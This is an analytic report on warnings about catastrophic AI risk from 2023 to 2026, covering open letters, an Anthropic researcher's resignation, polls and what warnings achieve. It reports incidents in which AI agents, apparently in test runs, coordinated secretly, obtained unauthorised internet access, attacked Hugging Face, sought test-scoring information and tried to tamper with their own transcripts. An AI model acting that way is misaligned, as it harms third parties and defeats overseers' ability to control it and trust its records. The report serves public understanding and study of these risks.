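# Public and political responses to warnings about catastrophic AI risk, and what they achieve

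## Who warns of catastrophic AI risk, and how to tell what a warning achieves

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes deaths or damage on a vast scale, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Since 2023, many AI researchers have publicly warned of it, as have some employees and several heads of the companies that build the most capable systems. Companies and governments have since announced pledges, pauses and laws. It is hard to tell whether the warnings caused any of these, because AI was also advancing quickly over the same period, which gave people other reasons to act.

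In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk without defining them. "Catastrophic" works best as the broadest term because it covers both extinction and disasters that most of humanity would survive. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

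Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, but exact definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, has used two. Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The *Statement on Superintelligence*, the site where the institute collects signatures for that prohibition, uses the wording "essentially all cognitive tasks". A system could meet the first definition well before the second, so anyone enforcing a ban would have to choose one.

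In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a study from CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University), the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote back in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

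People who warn of catastrophe expect it to come either from accident or misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen, or from an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The second is more prominent in the literature, and Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning behind it. People cannot specify exactly what they want, and almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and keep running, since it cannot achieve the goal once it has stopped. If AI starts to improve itself, its abilities could quickly pass human ones, and people who then tried to correct its goals would face resistance from a system better at strategy than they are. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise it freely, still holds that humans could lose control, though Fortune (2026) reports that he now also warns of mass unemployment under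 the present economic system. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to "playing Russian roulette", as quoted in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected a gradual and manageable transition, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

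Sceptics reject different steps in the argument for catastrophic risk. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in April 2024, and did not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on present-day harms, regards the talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Both statements, which Swoboda and colleagues collected, predate the incidents of 2026. Others question how fast AI will advance. CSET reports that some observers see AI tools in human-directed research as about as mundane as the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Opinion in the field is fairly evenly split. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data from over 2,700 researchers,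 of whom 38% to 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of disaster on this scale. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute.

### Four kinds of warning

A joint expert statement is a short text signed by many people. It usually contains little new information, and its influence comes from the number and standing of its signatories. The clearest example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), whose organisers wanted to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

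An insider warning comes from someone who works or has worked at a frontier developer and may know things that outsiders do not. For example, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. Outsiders can seldom check what an insider has seen, so the warning's credibility depends largely on whether others with similar access support it.

Heads of AI companies also issue warnings. According to AP, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction". Gebru's suspicion applies most directly to these warnings, since claiming that a product could end civilisation also implies that it is powerful. But company heads can act on their own warnings without waiting for a legislature, which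 makes it easier to compare their words with their conduct.

An incident disclosure reports something that has already happened. In July and August 2026, OpenAI published accounts of an incident involving roughly 1,200 internal AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), which it had set to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Such a disclosure can become a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm or near miss that moves a problem up the political agenda.

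### The joint statements, 2023 to 2026

The series begins with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to begin a "public and verifiable" pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that they were not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to products already on the market. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. The list later grew to more than 31,000 names, including Russell and the Montréal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of superintelligence,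 refused to sign. He argued in TIME that six months was better than nothing but far too little, because the danger lies in what happens once AI is smarter than people.

No such pause took place. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* credits the letter with renewing governments' sense of urgency, but records that the companies kept accelerating and spent vast sums on infrastructure. The source is thin, though consistent with everything that followed. By September 2026, OpenAI had reached GPT-6, and Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, was running a frontier AI developer.

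In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, took the opposite approach and asked for almost nothing specific. It declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed, including Hinton and Bengio. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who presumably would not have signed a demand to stop training. In 2024 a group of international scientists issued a statement with a narrower demand. They proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) takes their statement as its starting point.

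The Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. Later totals are unreliable. The statement's site has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another group's petition, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters has shown 134,015.

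It is debatable how much the signatories were asking for. Russell, who signed, told the institute that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that no reasonable version of the prohibition would much affect AI development over the next few years. If he is right, a developer could carry on as before, at least for a while, without defying the signatories.

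The most recent of these warnings is a research paper by Chan and colleagues on automated AI research, published on 28 September 2026, whose 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, are also authors, which makes the paper partly an insider warning, although the authors wrote in a personal capacity (Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

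Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They describe a software loop in which AI systems that are good at research act as extra researchers and produce better systems. Developers can put these to work almost at once, without waiting for new chip factories. The loop's course depends on the returns to research effort, a quantity *r* that compares the growth of this artificial workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. If AI took over all of the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's advance at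 today's pace would take about five weeks.

The argument depends heavily on those conditions, as the paper acknowledges. The estimates of *r* rest on limited historical data. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. The paper concludes only that the pathway is coherent and fits the existing evidence, not that it will happen.

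Their demands are conditional too. They want governments to require reports on how far companies have automated their research, and to consider placing outside auditors inside some of them. They also want ways to pace or constrain this automation, including options to pause particular research workloads, and emergency plans in case it moves too fast for anyone to keep up. Unlike the signatories of March 2023, they do not call for an immediate halt.

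### Where a warning can have an effect

A warning can have an effect at six response stages. Each stage requires a different test of whether the warning worked, and each has a similar-looking result that people often mistake for success.

| Response stage | What would count as an effect | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | News outlets or platforms carry the warning to people who would otherwise have missed it | A long list of signatures |
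| Opinion | People who met the warning change their views, compared with similar people who did not | A high level of worry in a single poll |
| Agenda | Legislators or ministers give the problem time: a hearing, an inquiry, a bill | A passing remark by a politician |
| Commitment | A company or state promises something it had not promised before | A restatement of existing policy |
| Rule | A law or order creates a duty that a court or public authority can enforce | A bill that never passes |
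| Conduct | A developer trains, tests, guards or releases its models differently than it otherwise would have | A delay with a commercial or technical cause |

The stages need not come in this order. A company that discovers an incident can change its conduct before journalists learn of it, and a government can make a rule that few voters know about. Success at one stage also does not guarantee success at the next. The 2023 pause letter reached the first stage and, if the account of governmental urgency is right, the third, but it did not produce the conduct its signatories wanted.

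Conduct is the hardest stage to judge because it requires comparing what developers did with what they would have done without the warning. If no developer had released a stronger model in the six months after the letter, that would have looked like compliance, but training runs can last months, so the gap could have occurred anyway.

### Why timing proves little

When a response follows a warning, something else may have caused both. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for critics' claim that talk of extinction inflates investment in AI. The two did rise together, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the researchers offered a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT set off both. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer, but the logic holds regardless, and it also applies to claims that warnings caused something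 good.

A political response that closely follows a warning was not necessarily caused by it, as the last days of September 2026 show. The day after Hinton, Bengio and the others published their paper, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, which can hardly have been drawn up overnight. As Olson (2026) noted in his report on the paper, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Axios had also just revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour, most of them not known to have done any harm. By December the causes had multiplied. AP described a Congress under pressure from rogue cyberattacks by AI models, warnings from company heads, a public that wanted AI kept under human control, new state laws, advocacy campaigns and a dispute over whether Nvidia's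 most powerful chips could reach Beijing, all while the Democrats prepared to take control.

Four kinds of evidence help to separate these influences. The cleanest is an experiment in which researchers show a warning to a randomly chosen group, withhold it from another, and compare their answers. Random assignment controls for common causes, such as news that both groups have lived through. The method works well for measuring effects on opinion but badly for the later stages, because nobody can randomly assign parliaments or companies to hear a warning.

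For those stages, the best evidence available is often the reasons that decision makers give. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, told the Senate that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say the technology is beyond control. His statement is direct evidence that he drew his argument from expert warnings, but weaker evidence that they formed his view, since politicians and executives choose their public reasons with an audience in mind.

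The order of events is more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. OpenAI had already paused the training of its most capable models when the September paper appeared, so the paper cannot have caused that pause. A response that comes after a warning could still have had another cause.

How much credit a warning deserves for a new law also depends on what was already under way. California, New York and the European Union had all adopted reporting frameworks for frontier developers in 2025, before Chan and colleagues asked for mandatory reporting on automated research. They judge that those frameworks either cover a company's internal use of AI for research inadequately or fail to specify which indicators it must report. If a legislature now passes a reporting law, the warning can be credited with, at most, what the law adds to the existing rules and the drafts already in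 circulation.

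## How a warning reaches a mass audience

A warning about AI usually begins as a private worry. Before it reaches a mass audience, someone with relevant knowledge has to accept the consequences of speaking and find an outlet. Colleagues then support or contradict the warning, other people pass it on, and politicians decide whether to take it up. Most warnings stop at one of these steps. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 went through all of them in about a day, so it shows each step clearly but is a poor guide to how warnings normally fare.

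### The cost of speaking

Employees' warnings are valuable because employees have inside access, but that access comes with a contract and usually with shares. Hinton had fairly little to lose by leaving Google in May 2023, since he was 75 and already among the most honoured scientists in his field. Hinton told The New York Times that he had thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner, as Lichtenberg recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

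Younger researchers often have more to lose. Developers pay them partly in shares that vest, or become their property, only after a set period of work. Anyone who leaves earlier forfeits the unvested shares, so a worried employee has a reason to keep waiting for the next vesting date. As a result, the people who speak in public are probably more likely to be already rich or to have joined too recently to have built up much. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked there for years and presumably had their stock.

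Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise to never criticise the company, and threatened those who refused with the loss of vested shares, which they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees who stayed silent were content with the company or bound by the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance there, refused to sign, which he estimated would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares.

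The following month, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raised concerns about risk, and to let staff report such concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish staff who went public after other ways of raising concerns had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws deal mostly with illegal conduct, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet regulated.

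Legislators have since closed part of that gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. To be protected, the employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it does not protect disclosures in newspaper interviews or on social media. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. The directive can also protect people who go public, for instance if official channels have failed. Neither regime offers much protection to employees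 who warn that the industry as a whole is heading towards disaster without breaking the law.

How much someone loses by speaking also affects whether people believe them. Suppose a dramatic resignation brings publicity worth *b* but forfeits shares worth *c*. Someone who does not believe the warning will resign only if *b* is greater than *c*. A sincere person also gains *m*, the relief of no longer helping to build something frightening, and will resign if *b* + *m* is greater than *c*. When *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *m*, only sincere people resign, so onlookers can infer that anyone who resigns is sincere. Economists call this costly signalling. When *c* is close to zero, as it is for someone adding a name to a popular letter, both kinds of people act and onlookers learn little. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* makes a similar point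 in everyday terms, that a warning is harder to dismiss when someone gives up real money to make it. The sacrifice is evidence that the person believes the warning, but the belief may still be mistaken.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, something like a loss of control over AI happened on a small scale. For years before that, sceptics could answer warnings about loss of control by pointing out that nothing of the kind had happened. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the attackers as a handful of models, which is compatible with the figure of 1,200 agents because a developer can run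 many copies of the same model at once.

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports alongside OpenAI's on 26 August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be seeking information on how the test was scored, rather than the answers. This supports one part of the older warnings, that a system pursuing a narrow goal may break rules its makers took for granted and conceal what it is doing, but it does not show that such systems can outwit humanity. Coxon made the same distinction in a CNN interview, reported in TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje. "Zaistnieje ryzyko, że wszyscy możemy wyginąć"*, saying that present models could at worst break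 into systems and seriously damage infrastructure.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Anthropic and Meta also had models that left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. The press began calling such agents "rogue". In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) objects that the word makes software sound like a person and hides the questions that matter, including disclosure. In another incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to coordinate their work, and Moody writes that the company seems to have known about it for months before disclosing it.

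On 28 July, eight days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, Lichtenberg reports. By September, nearly 1,400 people had signed, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*. Two years earlier, nearly half of a group of thirteen had hidden their names, so speaking had evidently become much safer, at least for people who spoke alongside their bosses.

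### Coxon's first week

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He worked at both companies on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text, images and code. A week before he resigned from Anthropic, he switched to research on making models safer, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He was barely known even among San Francisco's AI safety advocates, according to a Wall Street Journal profile that Hindustan Times republished as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He told the Journal that he decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety.

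On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him at 7:46 pm Eastern time, and he posted a thread on X at 8:04, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to him. He must therefore have briefed the newspaper in advance. A post from an almost unused account could have been a hoax, so the interview helped to authenticate it, and the thread spread the news faster than the interview would have alone.

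Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces the thread, in which Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in public express fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but felt they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic about coordination between US companies, but thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He closed by urging researchers still inside the companies to call for different conditions.

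His account of what his colleagues believe is testimony, which they can confirm or deny, while his statement to the Journal that AI could slip out of control by the end of 2027 is a forecast. He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrongdoing. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss among themselves. SB 53 would probably not have helped him much, because he had done safety work for a week, his complaint was about the future, and he took it to a newspaper and a social network.

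Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human intentions, was the first to confirm Coxon's account, replying the same evening that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the exchange by the next morning. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models was low, which many shorter accounts left out. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing more capable models, wrote that concern about extinction tends to grow with seniority. The Free Press Journal reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a slowdown. Joe Benton called Coxon's account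 "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg lists Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but the Journal's profile says he had left for METR in late August.

This strongly supports the testimony, because Hubinger and Marks still worked at the company, gave their names, and could have contradicted Coxon. It supports the forecast much less, because people who work for the same company, move in the same social circle and read the same things can make the same mistake.

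By Wednesday, AP was reporting that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight", in an article that MPR News ran as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That evening, Mills counted over 115 million views, which is a different unit from people. X adds a view each time a logged-in user's screen displays a post, so someone who sees it on a phone and later on a laptop counts twice, and someone who scrolls past counts as much as someone who reads it all. Each post in a thread also has its own counter, and the 115 million is for the announcement at the top. Fewer people must have reached Coxon's remarks on coordination, perhaps far fewer. A view count shows that a platform displayed a message to a great many users, but not how many read it or changed their minds.

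Politicians also responded on Wednesday. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, said on the television programme *The View* that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", as International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reports. He added that Musk had told him the year before that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10% to 20%. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. House Democrats Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan called on Congress to act, and Lieu described the post as yet more evidence for a bill he already supported.

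These replies show that the warning reached legislators, but they are weaker evidence of its influence than they seem. Common Dreams notes that Sanders had announced his bill the previous week, and Cruz was already working on AI legislation. Coxon gave both men an occasion to speak and a new witness to cite. Trahan cited resigning researchers and escaping models in the same sentence, which suggests that the resignation and the incidents together influenced her.

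Anthropic did not dispute its former employee's warning. A spokesperson replied that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and that the industry should work together to pace the release of powerful models. Within 48 hours, the warning had also reached Britain, where a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

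### The attacks on his motives

Coxon's critics focused on who had helped him. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued on the *All-In* podcast that the message had spread through an existing advocacy network and that Coxon had produced no documents or data and revealed no hidden incident. The newsletter Amuse on X, which defended Sacks, reports that three professional advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes. One was Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. The newsletter also traces money for several of the groups involved to a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, though it concedes that no document shows him directing a post.

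In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (15 September 2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long disagreed with predictions of doom, argued that Coxon was a committed activist when he entered the industry and chose his moment to leave, rather than an employee who grew alarmed by his work. Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology. The following year he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation that funds effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to preventing AI catastrophe. Goertzel admits that he could not confirm the scholarship figure, and he thinks Coxon's fear is sincere.

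Coxon told The Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it. The Post judged that people who called him a plant had "little evidence". Althouse (2026), writing on a blog sceptical of Coxon's account, took that phrase as an admission that there was some evidence (*I'm real and these are my real beliefs*). Coxon acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to amplify the announcement, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). When Bret Baier of Fox News asked him on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered "Not at all", which is hard to reconcile with the group chat. Later that month, the news site Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm had been helping to arrange his interviews.

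The evidence supports a weaker version of the charge. Friends and advocates helped launch the thread, and Coxon played down their role. But none of his critics has shown that anyone recruited him or told him what to say, and the colleagues who confirmed his account did so under their own names. A push from ten people, or from several advocacy groups, also cannot account for more than 100 million views. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that if money and organisation could buy that kind of attention, the AI industry would have a better image. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to an industry-backed political fund, ran its own campaign, in which marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat.

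### Why the resignation travelled further than the letter

The employees' letter appeared six weeks before Coxon's thread and had more than a thousand signatories, some far more eminent than he was, but it drew no comparable reaction. Earlier resignations also got less attention. Lichtenberg puts Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 at 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 at roughly 1 million in its first 48 hours.

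Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against data centres, which gave many people their own reason to distrust the industry. Three sets of polling data show that this shift happened in February and March 2026. It may help to explain why Coxon reached so many more people than Hinton or Leike, who spoke before the backlash. It does little to explain why he reached more people than the July letter, because opinion had shifted months before either warning appeared.

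The difference in personal sacrifice is a better explanation. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, whereas the letter's signatories kept their jobs and signed alongside senior colleagues. Mills gives no value for the shares, and Coxon still owns stock in OpenAI, so the size of his sacrifice is uncertain. But his story was easy to grasp, and reporters had one person to interview rather than a list of signatories.

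The wording probably mattered as well. Officials can work with a request to support tools to pace AI development, but most other people will skip it. Coxon wrote that the technology could kill everyone and named the companies responsible. Sharma had also resigned from Anthropic with an alarming message, but his was a two-page letter with footnotes, about "interconnected crises" beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry, as Tech Brew (2026) reports. Plain wording was not enough by itself, however. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, called the race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble" in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and no comparable reaction followed.

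Events between July and September had also heightened concern about AI. The full reports on the Hugging Face attack appeared on 26 August, and further incidents came to light in the days around the resignation. The newsletter Interconnects describes Coxon's departure as a fairly ordinary safety resignation that came at a volatile moment. Chance may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites research on availability cascades, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can decide whether a cascade starts, and a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

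One resignation and one letter are too little evidence to show how much each of these factors contributed. A randomised experiment could separate some of them by attributing the same claim to a resigning employee, a serving employee or a thousand signatories, but it could not recreate the climate of September 2026. Reach is also only one measure of success. Anthropic's spokesperson and Amodei both answered Coxon in the language of pacing, which the July signatories had used in their letter's title. The letter, which few members of the public noticed, may have given company heads a response they could accept.

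### Whether talk of doom is marketing

People who suspect that these warnings serve the companies give two reasons. The first is that the warnings advertise a powerful product. The timing in September was convenient. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to list its shares and was aiming for mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own offering. The second is that fear leads to regulation that only large companies can afford to comply with. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted by 404 Media).

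Neither version of the charge requires anyone to lie. A company may hire people who sincerely fear AI, attract investors who are impressed by that fear, and prosper as a result. Sincere belief and commercial advantage would then support each other, so evidence that an employee means what he says would not refute the charge.

Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That addresses his Anthropic shares but not his OpenAI stock, which would presumably gain from excitement about AI and lose from the slowdown he wants. His denial that the fears are a "marketing stunt" is more convincing alongside his claim that executives sound calmer in public than in private, since executives using fear as marketing would normally sound more alarmed in public. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports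 that Amodei rejected Sacks's charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's call for beneficial AI, and that the investor Reid Hoffman vouched for the company. These 2025 defences were less helpful because a company bent on regulatory capture would also give assurances of good intent.

The laws that companies support are better evidence. If Anthropic wanted regulation to hurt smaller rivals, it should favour rules that burden them most. It endorsed SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes Anthropic but almost no start-ups. That counts against the second version of the charge, at least for this law. Anthropic could still benefit in subtler ways, such as by gaining a reputation for responsibility that wins customers. The industry is also divided over regulation, and an industry-funded political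 group has spent millions opposing candidates who favour it.

Internal documents would test the first version. The marketing explanation would be much stronger if executives showed less fear in messages they never expected to become public than in their speeches, and Coxon's account would be much stronger if they showed more. The stock-market listings offer another test. A company selling shares in the United States must describe its material risks in a prospectus and can be sued over misleading statements, so executives have less freedom there than in an interview. If a company warned the public of extinction but told investors only about competition and lawsuits, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

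## What warnings change in public opinion

We can't tell from the view count of Jacob Coxon's thread whether it changed anyone's mind. Polls are the usual evidence on that, but reports about them often mix up concern (how worried people say they are), policy preference (what they want governments or companies to do) and salience (how much an issue affects what they think about or how they vote). Someone can be very worried about AI and favour a pause in its development, but still vote entirely on the price of petrol.

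A single poll cannot show where an opinion came from. Surveys of the same people before and after a warning are more informative, and randomised experiments are more informative still.

### Hearing the argument in person

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed his case for another 35 with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of audience surveys taken at the start and end. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

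The main question was how likely future AI would be to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies carried on "largely unimpeded". People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. This overstates the effect, because the median can only move by whole ranges. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

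Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. The average rise was 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any explanation. The broader pattern is easier to explain, because people who already know an argument have had time to take it into account.

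The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who were given the same statement in July 2023. The audience's initial estimate of the danger was about ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023, although the researchers were not told to assume unimpeded development.

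The study had no control group, but the influence of other events is a minor worry because the two surveys were only about an hour apart. A bigger problem is that people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer he hopes for, even anonymously. Surveying a second audience that heard a sceptic would have helped show how much of the shift came from this. Soares both gave the talk and helped write the study. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the result exaggerates the effect. Nobody surveyed the audience again after that evening, so the study supports at most the claim that an hour of argument can raise interested newcomers' estimates by the end of the evening.

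### The distraction objection

Timnit Gebru and other critics think talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI is already doing. If this is true of the public, people who read about extinction should become less worried about problems such as biased decisions or lost jobs, and that can be tested.

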